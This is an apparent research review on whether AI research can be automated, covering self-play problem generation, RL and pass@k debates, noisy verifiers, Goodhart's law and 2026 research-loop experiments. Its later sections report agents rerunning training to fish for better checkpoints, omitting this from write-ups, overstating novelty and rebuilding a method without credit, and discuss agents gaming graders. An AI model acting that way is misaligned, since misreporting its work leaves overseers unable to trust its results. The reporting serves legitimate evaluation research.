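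The method raised the average mathematics score of one model with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) by 10.9 points and that of a version specialized in code by 15.2, although all the practice problems were about code. The combined score in mathematics and coding was 1.8 points higher than that of the best earlier models, which had trained on human-written problems. Larger models gained more. But these models had already learned from a huge amount of human text and code, whereas AlphaGo Zero started with random weights. The result shows that a model can make its own exercises, but not how far they can take it beyond what people have written.

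### Why these runs level off

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing self-play methods stop improving during long runs, although a proposer and solver could in principle improve together forever. The researchers gave 3,323 problems to a seven-billion-parameter model that writes proofs in Lean. When the proposer's reward depended only on how hard its problems were, the proposer learned to write long, artificial ones. More than 80% came to end in a chain of alternatives joined by "or", compared with under 10% of the original problems. The new problems were suitably hard and the solver could learn to solve them, but doing so barely helped it with the problems the researchers cared about.

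To fix this, they added a third role, the guide, which is a copy of the original model that scores each new problem for clarity and for relevance to a particular unsolved one. The proposer's problems must do well on both the guide's scores and the difficulty formula. With this change, the system eventually solved almost 10% of the 1,346 problems that ordinary reinforcement learning had never solved, though it used about twice as many attempts. It overtook a model almost a hundred times larger, but the comparison favored the small model, which had practiced on these same problems for around 200 rounds while the large one had four tries at each.

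Bailey and colleagues also fitted a curve to the results to estimate what share of the problems each method would eventually solve. The estimates were 67.1% with the guide and 65.5% without it, a gap only slightly larger than the 1.1-point uncertainty they found in the fit. The apparent ceiling of 67.1% is not good evidence of a hard wall, because they chose a type of curve that always levels off.

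The solver can also cause a plateau. With one common training method, it soon gave nearly the same answer every time, so it either always solved a given problem or never did. The proposer gets no reward in either case, so it stopped learning. Keeping the proposer fixed avoided the artificial problems, but the solver then learned all it could from that proposer.

Loss of variety can be hard to notice. *R-Diverse* (2026) found that problems may differ within each batch while the same kinds return in later batches, or may be worded differently while testing the same skill. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) reports that the variety of a proposer's problems stalled early in training, at about the point where solvers had stopped improving in earlier work. That system checked answers only by whether the solver's attempts agreed with each other, so a solver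 that made the same mistake every time would pass. According to *Survive or Collapse* (2026), the proposer's choice of problems can then reinforce the error.

These failures have no close equivalent in Go, where a player can make the game hard for its opponent only by playing well. A proposer, by contrast, can make a problem hard without making it useful to learn from. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) argues that once a model has extracted the useful information from its own problems, further training only teaches it to imitate itself.

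*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) gives a condition under which this need not happen. It models theorems as a network in which related theorems are linked. If the network is well connected, the number of proved theorems grows exponentially even if the proposer only moves at random from one theorem to a linked one. If the network consists of clusters with few links between them, the proposer may spend most of its time in one cluster. Nobody knows which kind of network better describes the ideas that matter in AI research.

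### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

The search argument relies on training to raise *p*, the chance that one attempt succeeds. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards lets a model solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after this training. They gave each model many tries at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any one of *k* tries was correct, a measure called pass@*k*.

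The trained models did better with one try at each problem, but the original models overtook them in mathematics, coding and problems involving images when both had tens or hundreds of tries. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 tries than its trained version.

Suppose, for example, training raises a model's chance of solving one problem from 10% to 80% and lowers its chance of solving another from 1% to zero. Average success on the first try across the two problems rises from 5.5% to 40%. But in 256 tries, the original model would almost certainly solve the first problem and have a 92% chance of solving the second, which the trained model can't solve.

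Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems and found that the original model had produced at least one sound solution to most of them, so lucky guesses do not explain the result. They also found that a model could gain new abilities by learning from a stronger model's solutions. This helps a laboratory catch up, but a laboratory with the strongest model has no better one to learn from. They left open whether much longer training or better exploration would change the result.

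AlphaGo Zero's lookahead found better moves than its network could alone, which gave training a better target than the network's own guesses. Ordinary reinforcement learning for language models, by contrast, has only the model's own attempts to learn from. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that, without some outside source of exploration, training mainly shifts probability among solutions the model could already produce, and may lose some of them. Researchers who applied reinforcement learning to the results of machine-learning experiments similarly found that the average idea improved but the best one did not.

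### Replies to Yue and colleagues

One reply is that a model can gain new abilities even when the total number of problems it can solve does not rise. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, followed individual problems that a model had failed in all 256 tries. Some became solvable during ordinary training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. They argue that this happens because most training goes into problems the model can already solve. If a model solves a problem once in eight tries, it is already almost certain to solve it within 256, so more practice on that problem cannot add to the set it can solve and may make its answers less varied. In one run, continuing from the fifth pass through the training problems to the twentieth raised first-try success only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while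 success within 256 tries fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

They then trained only on problems that the model had just failed eight times out of eight. This pushes the model away from its wrong answers, which makes all its other answers somewhat more likely. On difficult benchmarks, the trained model's success rate in 256 tries rose above the original model's. A refined version of the method raised this rate from 53.3% to 63.3% on a 2025 mathematics competition, but that is a gain of only three problems out of 30. On three larger benchmarks, the gain was at most 0.4 percentage points. The experiment shows that the loss of coverage is avoidable, but it is weaker evidence that coverage can expand greatly.

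Partial credit can produce a much bigger change. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used families of programming tasks that a model had never fully solved. It first rewarded the model for the share of tests that its programs passed, and then only for passing them all. For about 450 training steps after the switch, the model succeeded less than 1% of the time. Then it suddenly found the key strategy and went on to solve nearly all the tasks. Stopping the run after 400 steps would have made it look as if the model had hit a wall. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a related case for using easier problems to prepare the model for hard ones.

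A model can solve problems that were previously impractical by becoming more reliable, without learning any new kind of step. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a long chain of reasoning falls exponentially with its length. If a solution has 50 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it succeeds about once in 200 attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds 61% of the time. The difference between making old skills reliable and acquiring new ones may therefore matter less to a laboratory than it does in the debate.

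Another reply is that the models in such comparisons trained too briefly. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Shan Yang (2026) cites a 2025 report that longer training does expand the set of problems a model can solve. Yang tests 20 models, including ProRL v2, which comes from that line of work. On physics problems, ProRL v2's whole gain at its training limit came from finishing its answers before it ran out of tokens. Across all 20 models, problems that the original model had failed in all eight tries added at most 2.1 percentage points to the score on any of the four problem sets. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, and just 3.5% held up.

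This is strong evidence that most of the improvement in these models came from reliability and from finishing in time. It is weaker evidence about the limits of the method, because all 20 started from models that could already reason at length, which leaves less for training to add. The largest also had 32 billion parameters, probably far fewer than a leading model has.

### The newest evidence

Two papers from November 2026 again found that training mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a small model through 13 stages of training on school mathematics. First-try success rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, but their probes found no improvement in how well the model's internal activity distinguished sound from flawed reasoning. The share of problems the model solved at least once in 256 tries also rose, from 94.5%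 to 96.9%. They take this high share as proof that the model already had the knowledge, but the rise also shows that training does not always reduce the range of problems a model can solve.

*Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) studied problems where a familiar formula no longer applies because physical conditions have changed. Reinforcement learning improved the models a great deal overall but rarely fixed a type of problem that the original model had failed in all 64 tries. Neither more training nor a different reward helped.

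The clearest account of why such problems resist training comes from Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026). In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, they trained very small language models on millions of simple puzzle games. In a typical game, a key usually opens a chest, but after two failures the better choice is to switch to a hammer. The researchers varied how often the games showed a player making this switch, and then applied reinforcement learning.

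When the switch appeared in one in 23 such decisions, nine out of ten runs with small groups of attempts learned it. When it appeared in at most one in 232, none of 90 runs did. Training even made the switch less likely, because it kept rewarding the key. Near the boundary, a run usually learned to switch for all nine tested rules or for none.

A run's chance of learning the switch depended on the expected number of groups of attempts in which the switch succeeded at least once. About 35 such groups gave a run an even chance of learning it, 10 gave it a one in ten chance and 80 gave it nine in ten. This also explained why larger groups did worse on the same number of attempts, since a second success within a group adds little. In later runs of the one in 232 case, with four or eight times the original budget, 15 of 20 learned the switch, almost exactly the number expected from this count.

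This partly reconciles the two sides. An action that is too rare looks permanently out of reach at a fixed budget, as in Yue's experiments, but a larger budget can bring it back. The budget needed rises steadily with rarity. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues calculate that a switch ten times rarer would need about 40 times the original budget for an even chance, so an extremely rare idea would still be out of practical reach. The models were tiny, with at most 85 million parameters, so the exact threshold may not apply to large ones.

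### From games to research

AlphaGo Zero's lookahead depended on having the complete rules of Go, which let it work out the consequences of a move without playing it. An automated researcher has no comparable rules for calculating how a new training method will turn out, so it has to run the experiment or guess. Formal mathematics is much closer to Go because its rules are also fixed, which may be part of why AI has advanced so quickly there.

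Games also take little computing time. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million in its three-day run, about 19 a second. The same number of five-minute experiments, the length used in autoresearch, would take one processor 47 years. A thousand processors could finish in 17 days, so a laboratory could run a search of this size on very small models. It could not do the same with full training runs, which take weeks or months on many thousands of chips. It also could not repeat a full run 400 times to find out whether a small improvement was real.

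Finally, a game-playing program's only purpose is to win. A change that wins more games against a wide range of opponents is an improvement by definition, whatever it does to the style of play. In 2020, Stockfish's developers could switch to a neural network for evaluating most positions and keep the same test, because what counted as a win had not changed. In AI research, the score usually stands in for some other goal. Researchers used held-out loss to guide the development of models that predict text, but it alone could not show whether a reasoning model had become better at solving problems, so they needed new tests as well as new methods.

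## Whether progress in AI research can be scored

Somebody has to choose how to score AI research, whereas the rules of Go determine the score. Cindy Wu argues, against Dwarkesh Patel, that making this choice is most of the work of building general AI. Wu warns that mistakes in it take a lot of work to fix later, and that somebody also has to build the data and practice environments that make the chosen score usable.

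Patel asks whether good measures of general progress exist and whether AI can produce data that improves results on them. As possible measures, he points to held-out loss, unfamiliar video games and open mathematical problems. On the question of data, he cites a study he helped to run, which used tens of thousands of dollars of computing, perhaps $100,000, to compare public training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in training on text than better designs did. The data improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter it and to generate synthetic text. Neither task needs an expert in medicine or law, and an automated loop can score both by training a small model on the new data and measuring its loss.

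That answer works for training on text. Wu's objection is stronger for the later stages of training, where a laboratory has to build a task and decide what counts as success. For instance, a practice environment for a customer-service agent contains somebody's definition of good service, and the agent will learn that definition, including its mistakes.

Patel's measures also differ in how much they would help a loop choose between two changes. Held-out loss can register a small improvement within minutes. A loop scored on unfamiliar video games would need a steady supply of new ones to avoid favoring versions that happen to suit the old ones. A count of solved problems gives no credit to models below a high level, and a change that cut training costs by 1% would probably not affect the count. His test of whether a system trained on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity would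 require training a new model from scratch for every score. A laboratory could use solved problems and rediscovered physics to confirm that its AI had become more capable, but not to guide a search through thousands of small changes.

### Which parts of research have a score

Scoring progress costs far more in some parts of AI research than in others. The costs in this table are order-of-magnitude estimates.

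| Work | Available score | Cost of one score |
|---|---|---|
| Making training code run faster | Running time, plus a check that the results match | Seconds to minutes |
| Changing the design or data of a small model | Held-out loss | Minutes to hours on one processor |
| Training a model to solve mathematics or coding problems | Share of new problems solved | Hours to days |
| Changing the recipe for a leading model | Loss and benchmark results of the finished model | Weeks or months on thousands of chips |
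| Making a model more useful to customers | Ratings and use after release | Weeks, with many people involved |
| Designing a new benchmark | Opinions of the researchers who would use it | Days of expert time |
| Choosing a research question, or explaining why a method works | None until later research bears it out | Often years |

The argument for search is strong in the top rows and weak in the bottom ones, so its overall strength depends on how much of a leading laboratory's work belongs in each. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, say they do not know how much of the development of leading models needs open-ended research and how much consists of improving well-specified scores.

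Experts can score research, but their judgments are expensive and noisy. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, and a rerun of the review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer could therefore submit many AI-written papers, get one accepted, and not disclose the rejections.

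### False acceptances

An imperfect verifier does the most damage when good ideas are rare. Suppose a loop tries 100,000 ideas, of which one in 1,000 is good. If the verifier accepts every good idea and 1% of the bad ones, it accepts 100 good ideas and 999 bad ones. Only about 9% of the accepted ideas are good, even though the verifier is right 99% of the time.

A second test removes most of the remaining bad ideas if its mistakes are independent of the first test's. With the same error rate, it passes the 100 good ideas and about ten of the 999 bad ones, so about 91% of the ideas that pass both tests are good. The second test can also cost much more per idea, because only 1,099 ideas reach it. If it cost 90 times as much per idea as the first, it would roughly double the total cost.

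Real tests also reject good ideas. If each test rejected half of the good ideas it received, 25 good ideas and ten bad ones would pass both, and the share of good ones would drop to 71%. The other 75 good ideas would be lost unless the loop happened to try them again.

Repeating a test does not correct a flaw that affects every run. Suppose an automated research loop tests 100 good ideas and about 100,000 bad ones, and one bad idea in 1,000 passes because of a fixed fault in the test, such as benchmark questions that also appear in the training data. About 100 bad ideas will pass however often the loop repeats the test, so at most half of the accepted ideas will be good. Only a different test, with different faults, can remove the remaining bad ideas. Formal mathematics largely avoids this problem because a proof checker almost never accepts an invalid proof, but benchmarks in AI research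 offer no such guarantee.

### The best of a thousand lucky runs

Chance can produce a convincing winner even when none of the ideas works. Two training runs with the same settings usually end with slightly different losses, because they start from different random weights and process the text in a different order. Suppose an automated loop tests 1,000 changes that have no effect and keeps the one with the best score. On average, that change will look about 3.2 standard deviations (the typical size of the random variation between runs) better than it is. The figure is 1.5 for the best of ten, 2.5 for the best of 100 and 4.9 for the best of a million. A result of 3.2 standard deviations would be strong evidence of a real effect in a single planned experiment, but it is no evidence of one when it is the best of a thousand.

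The remedy is to run the winner again from new random weights and ignore its original score. A worthless change will then do no better than average. The same illusion arises if a research agent reruns one experiment until it gets a lucky result, as some have done.

Noise slows a search but doesn't stop it, as long as some of the changes really help. For example, if the true effects of the changes vary half as much as the noise, the best-scoring of 1,000 changes will look about 3.6 noise standard deviations better than average, and about a fifth of that advantage will be real. Without fresh runs, the loop will therefore overestimate each gain about fivefold.

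### Goodhart's law

Fresh runs do not help if the score measures the wrong thing. Reed's essay takes its title from Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers use it for control.

Goodhart's law applies to a research loop because the loop selects changes by their score. Ordinary changes usually move the score and the goal together, because a better model also scores better. But some changes raise only the score, and a search for the highest score will find those too. Suppose the best real improvements raise a score by 2%, while one change in 10,000 triggers a fault in the scoring code that raises it by 50%. A loop that tries 100 changes has about a 1% chance of finding the fault. A loop that tries 100,000 will almost certainly find it and select it over every real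 improvement. More search therefore makes the result worse, whereas with random noise it only makes the score more exaggerated.

Researchers have tried to measure how often AI agents game their scores. For *TasteVal*, a benchmark of skill at choosing experiments, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had an AI auditor inspect every result the agents submitted, and checked the flagged ones by hand. They found no gaming in the final submissions of four leading models across about 180 runs, so the true rate on those tasks is probably below 2% if the auditor missed nothing. Kirgis and colleagues read their agents' logs and code and also found no significant gaming. The agents gave up attractive early claims when the evidence contradicted them.

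These results are encouraging, but audits like this only count broken rules, and a change can follow every rule yet improve only the score. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. This is a reviewer's impression and gives no rate. If it is right, it is a reason for caution about loops that use a language model as the judge, because a more capable agent may be better at getting high ratings as well as at doing the work.

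### From small models to large ones

AI researchers most often use a small model as a stand-in for the leading one. The small model may cost a few dollars or a few thousand to train, while the leading model costs hundreds of millions.

The small tests do not have to be very accurate to be useful. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 candidate changes, and their gains on the small model have a correlation of ρ with their gains on the large one. A correlation of 1 means that the small test predicts the large result perfectly, and 0 means that it predicts nothing. If both sets of gains follow a bell curve, the chance that the small test ranks two changes in the right order is

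½ + arcsin(ρ)/π

On average, the change that does best in the small tests gains ρ times 3.2 standard deviations on the large model. The table's last column shows how many changes the laboratory would have to test directly on the large model to find one as good.

| Correlation ρ | Chance that a small-scale ranking holds | Large-scale gain of the small-scale winner | Equivalent number of large tests |
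|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80% | 2.6 standard deviations | about 130 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 1.6 standard deviations | about 12 |
| 0.2 | 56% | 0.6 standard deviations | 2 or 3 |

Even if small tests rank a third of pairs wrongly, testing a thousand ideas with them finds about as good an idea as testing a dozen with large ones. This saves money if a small test costs a ten-thousandth as much as a large one. If the correlation between small and large results were 0.2, the loop would still save money, but it would find very little however many ideas it tried, because going from a thousand ideas to a million raises the expected top score on the small test only from 3.2 to 4.9 standard deviations above the mean.

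The bell curve does not show the worst case, which is a change that looks harmful on a small model but helps a large one. Suppose an old method has a loss of 3.00 in the small test, and the loss falls by 0.10 with each tenfold increase in computing. A new method starts at 3.05 but falls by 0.12 each time. The new method looks worse in the small test. The two are equal at about 300 times the computing, and at 10,000 times the new method is ahead, with a loss of 2.57 against 2.60. A loop that runs only the small test will reject the new method every time, because the mistake comes from the size of the test rather than from chance.

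A laboratory can sometimes predict such a crossing. If it tests both methods at one, ten and 100 times the original computing, it will see the new method's disadvantage shrink from 0.05 to 0.03 to 0.01. But the three tests together use more than 100 times as much computing as the small one alone, so the laboratory can run them for only a few candidates, and it needs some reason to choose a method that did worse in the small test. The random variation between runs must also be well below 0.01 for the trend to be visible.

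It is harder to say how often real rankings hold, because the companies that train the largest models seldom publish their comparisons. Karpathy's 20 changes also worked on a second model, which is encouraging, but that model was only modestly larger. Three of KataGo's most useful changes did little early in training, which suggests that short runs can undervalue useful changes, though this is evidence about training time and not model size. TasteVal doesn't settle the question either, because all its experiments ran on a single graphics processor. Jaffe and Sherburn say that a different computing budget could change both their scores and the trend they found.

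### Recognizing a good answer

Where no verifier exists, a loop can have the model judge its own work. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain tested how well this works on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The answers are whole numbers, so Jain could check the models' choices exactly. For each of 86 problems, each model made eight attempts and then picked the answer it trusted most.

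GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one correct answer on 54.7% of the problems but picked a correct one on only 41.9%. On 11 problems, it produced a correct answer but chose a wrong one. It still did better than random choice, which would have been right about 35% of the time. By judging its own answers, GPT-5.4-mini achieved 36% of the possible gain over random choice, and Gemini-3.5-flash achieved 43%. Choosing the most common answer did not close the gap between producing a correct answer and picking one.

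Jain also tried other models as the judge. A stronger one raised the score by 3.5 percentage points, or three more correct choices out of 86 problems, and a weaker one lowered it by 2.3 points, or two fewer. These differences are too small to establish much. Jain describes the gap as a structural ceiling on how far a model can improve by itself, and reports that it was wider for the better of the two problem solvers. Two models are weak evidence for a trend, and neither was the largest of its family. The experiment does show that a model can be much better at producing good answers than at recognizing them, even in mathematics.

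### Judging research before the results are in

Research proposals are harder to judge than competition answers, and it is harder to check whether the judgment was right. Every test of this skill needs its own stand-in for research quality. *TastyBench* used how quickly papers gain citations. Models were quite bad at predicting this, but the project's researchers suspected that citations were a flawed measure. For *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,099 real proposals and labeled them using peer reviewers' comments. Experts also judged a subset of 327 from the proposals alone.

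*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how often models agree with experienced AI safety researchers about which of two proposals is better. The researchers scored pairs of proposals, discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. *TASTE* keeps only the 92 pairs on which they reported strong confidence. Even so, it estimates that a human researcher would agree with the final preferences only 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

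With only 92 pairs, chance can move a score by ten percentage points, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. A reader of the *TASTE* announcement objected that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that Fable 5 had used few tokens and could not search the web. More effort might raise both scores. The labels are also opinions, so a model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks for disagreeing with them.

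TasteVal relies on experimental results rather than opinions. The model under test acts as the researcher. It reads a problem, such as how best to select training data, and describes an experiment in words. A separate coding agent, the same for every participant, runs the experiment and reports the result, and the researcher decides what to try next. The researcher can continue until it has used 40 hours of computing on one graphics processor or 120 hours have passed. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, at least two for each of the eight tasks, and compared the models with the best expert on each task.

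The main measure is a multiplier: the computing time an expert needs to reach a certain score, divided by the time a model needs. If an expert takes 40 hours and a model takes 20, the model's multiplier is two. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.37), at about one-thirtieth of the experts' cost. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before.

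This is the best evidence so far that language models can acquire part of what skeptics call research taste. The computing budget limited how many experiments the models could run, so they could not simply try everything. But while the newest models match an expert's result much sooner than earlier ones did, the amount by which they exceed it has not grown at the same pace. Their final scores have doubled relative to the experts' every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn also gave every participant a fixed question and a reliable score, and they chose tasks with quick feedback.

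When they put their estimate into an existing forecasting model of AI progress, the probability that improvements in taste alone would lead to runaway acceleration rose from 51% to 88%. They describe the substitution as naive, and it is valid only if skill on these eight tasks reflects skill at the research that matters in a leading laboratory, and if the recent trend continues.

TASTE and TasteVal may disagree because they test different parts of AI research. In TasteVal, a model that makes a poor choice sees a poor result and can change course, while in TASTE it has to pick the better proposal without any experiment. Together, the results are consistent with a model that is good at learning from scores but still poor at judging without them.

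### Six days on an open question

Kirgis and colleagues tested an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 on whole research projects. They gave it the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when data in a table no longer resembles the data a model was built for. The agent worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to spend on the model and further credit for graphics processors. The original researchers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

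Reviewers rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas scored 2 and the paper on tables scored 1. The reviewers criticized the choice of data and experiments, conclusions that did not follow from the evidence, and writing so dense that they struggled to tell what the agent had done.

The agents did much better at the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faults in their computing environment and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no technical help. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. The agents also started with hypotheses similar to the human authors', so a lack of ideas was not the immediate problem.

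Both agents went wrong in deciding which ideas to keep. They began with their most ambitious hypotheses, tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial data, and dropped them within the first ten hours. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Neither fundamentally changed its approach after that, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. In search terms, each agent built its own verifier, which had a high rate of false rejections, and made very few attempts.

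The agents also had access to AI reviewers, which makes the experiment more informative about scores. In 15 rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that human reviewers later made, but mixed them with minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the experiments. They also gave too much weight to an outside AI reviewer that was more lenient than the others.

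Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models may be better at judging research than at producing it, the opposite of what Jain found in mathematics. If models are better judges, a laboratory could use their judgements as a reward to train models to produce better research. Kirgis and colleagues add that their experiment cannot confirm this, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. A test would need both good and bad papers.

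The study is small, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They may also have favored the approach they had taken themselves. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and different software produced nearly all the same failures, so the original harness is less likely to be the cause. Stronger models have come out since, including the one that beat the experts on TasteVal. The study shows that in mid-2026 an agent could do nearly all the technical work of a research project and still fail to answer the question.

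### When models outgrow the tests

A laboratory also needs scores for the finished models, or it cannot tell whether its loop has reached a plateau. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes on tasks that a model can complete 50% of the time. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the horizon of recent models such as GPT-6 Astra had reached about a working week and was doubling every 3.6 months.

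Measurements become less reliable as models improve. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 had succeeded at so much of the test that few tasks remained to show its limit, and the human times for many of the longest tasks were guesses. METR has since added much longer tasks, but most of their human times are estimates too. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that it is becoming more difficult to measure these capabilities.

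The trend in METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were consistently too long or too short, and counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. An error that affects all tasks equally shifts every model's horizon by the same factor, so the doubling time stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time, and ErnestScribbler could not rule one out because METR may have recruited stronger people for the harder tasks.

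A steady trend on the test can still exaggerate progress on the work it represents. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons projected from benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google published for real tasks inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the gap may come from comparing different kinds of tasks and from the projection itself. But OpenAI reports that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original, more verifiable tasks, so at least the direction of the difference is probably right.

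For its November update, METR added tasks that need judgement. In one, models had to design a new AI evaluation, and METR's staff rated the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. However, METR rated the newest designs, from models such as Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar", and those from a year earlier as "clearly below the bar". This is progress on a skill the loops badly need, because designing an evaluation means defining a score, which Wu says is most of the work. METR has only a few tasks of this kind, and Matt Putz, one of its researchers, expects that trends on them will remain hard to establish. It could therefore take a long time to notice if models stopped improving at this kind of work.

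## Whether research loops keep improving or level off

If the search argument is right, a loop working on a task with a usable score should keep finding improvements as it runs more experiments. In 2026 several teams ran loops long enough to test this, and some tried to restart a loop that had stopped.

### Ten rounds of search

*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes changes in plain English and writes the code for them, and a scheduler runs dozens of the altered programs at once. Its speed task was to train a 124-million-parameter language model to a fixed held-out loss as quickly as possible on eight GPUs. Its mathematics task was to improve the reinforcement learning that teaches a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve math problems.

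The evolutionary search began with a round of new ideas. Each later round mixed variations on ideas that had beaten the starting program with ideas that had to differ from earlier ones, and the share of variations grew over time. In the speed task, each of ten rounds tested 80 ideas for 25 minutes each, or about 2,700 processor-hours per language model if every run finished.

In the mathematics task, the loop raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% that the best student achieved in a Stanford course with the same assignment. In the speed task, its best program cut the training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, making training 1.8 times as fast. But by December 2025, people competing on a public leaderboard had cut the time to 2.1 minutes, about 17 times as fast as the original.

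Building on the most successful earlier ideas helped. With GPT-5 and a budget of 240 ideas, evolutionary search, which works this way, matched independent sampling in the first round and pulled ahead in the second.

Only one of the three models, Claude 4.5 Opus, kept finding better programs with more rounds, and it did so on both tasks. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet levelled off early, but Sonnet still beat Opus on the mathematics task. Sonnet discovered early that a simpler training rule beat the standard one, tuned its settings, and stopped improving at 69.4%. Opus was still improving late in the search but never got above 61.6%.

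Ideas that needed new code were riskier than changes to existing settings. In the speed task, GPT-5's new-code ideas had an average loss of 3.89, much worse than the starting program's 3.26, while its changes to settings averaged 3.25. However, its best program came from an idea that needed new code.

This helps to explain what happened when Si and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B, an open model, by reinforcement learning, using each idea's experimental score as the reward, or zero if the code failed. Over 40 rounds of training on the mathematics task, the average score rose from 25% to 34%, but the best score in each round did not trend upward. Even the improved average was below the unmodified program's 48%, because so many ideas failed or lowered the score.

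The model had learned to favor simple ideas. At the start of training on the speed task, 51 of its 128 ideas were versions of two simple changes, and by the end 119 were. Its reasoning also became shorter, probably because long reasoning tended to produce complicated ideas whose code crashed. Yue and colleagues had found a similar loss of variety in mathematics. Si and colleagues briefly tried rewarding longer reasoning and penalizing similar ideas, but saw no clear benefit.

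These experiments show that a loop can find substantial improvements in ten rounds, and that the model making the proposals affects how soon it stops finding them. Si and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would help larger models.

### A method the models had not seen

The speed task rewards many separate improvements, several of which a model may have read about. InnovationEval, a harder test by the research group Epoch AI, requires an agent to invent a training method as good as one recently published by people. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports the first results.

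The target was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each agent got 3,000 processor-hours, about as much as one of Si's larger searches used, and had to beat a strong existing method.

On a generous assessment, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and counted only improvements within the rules. Even that smaller gain seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol knew. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

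Both agents nevertheless reported success. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the highest-scoring one, although they recognized in their reasoning that this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its reruns out. Both agents also overstated the novelty of their methods in their write-ups. A loop that behaves like this can appear to be improving after it has stopped, so someone has to check every result, which uses up some of the labor that automation was supposed to save.

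The later tests suggest that a lack of ideas was only part of the problem. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out after Epoch AI built the task, and both showed signs of having memorized details of SDPO. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method without acknowledging its source, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the paper's text.

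A discovery requires both a good idea and an implementation that works well enough to show that the idea is good. If an agent has the right idea once in 100 attempts and implements it properly one time in ten, it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. With better ideas alone, the agent would still fail to implement most of them properly.

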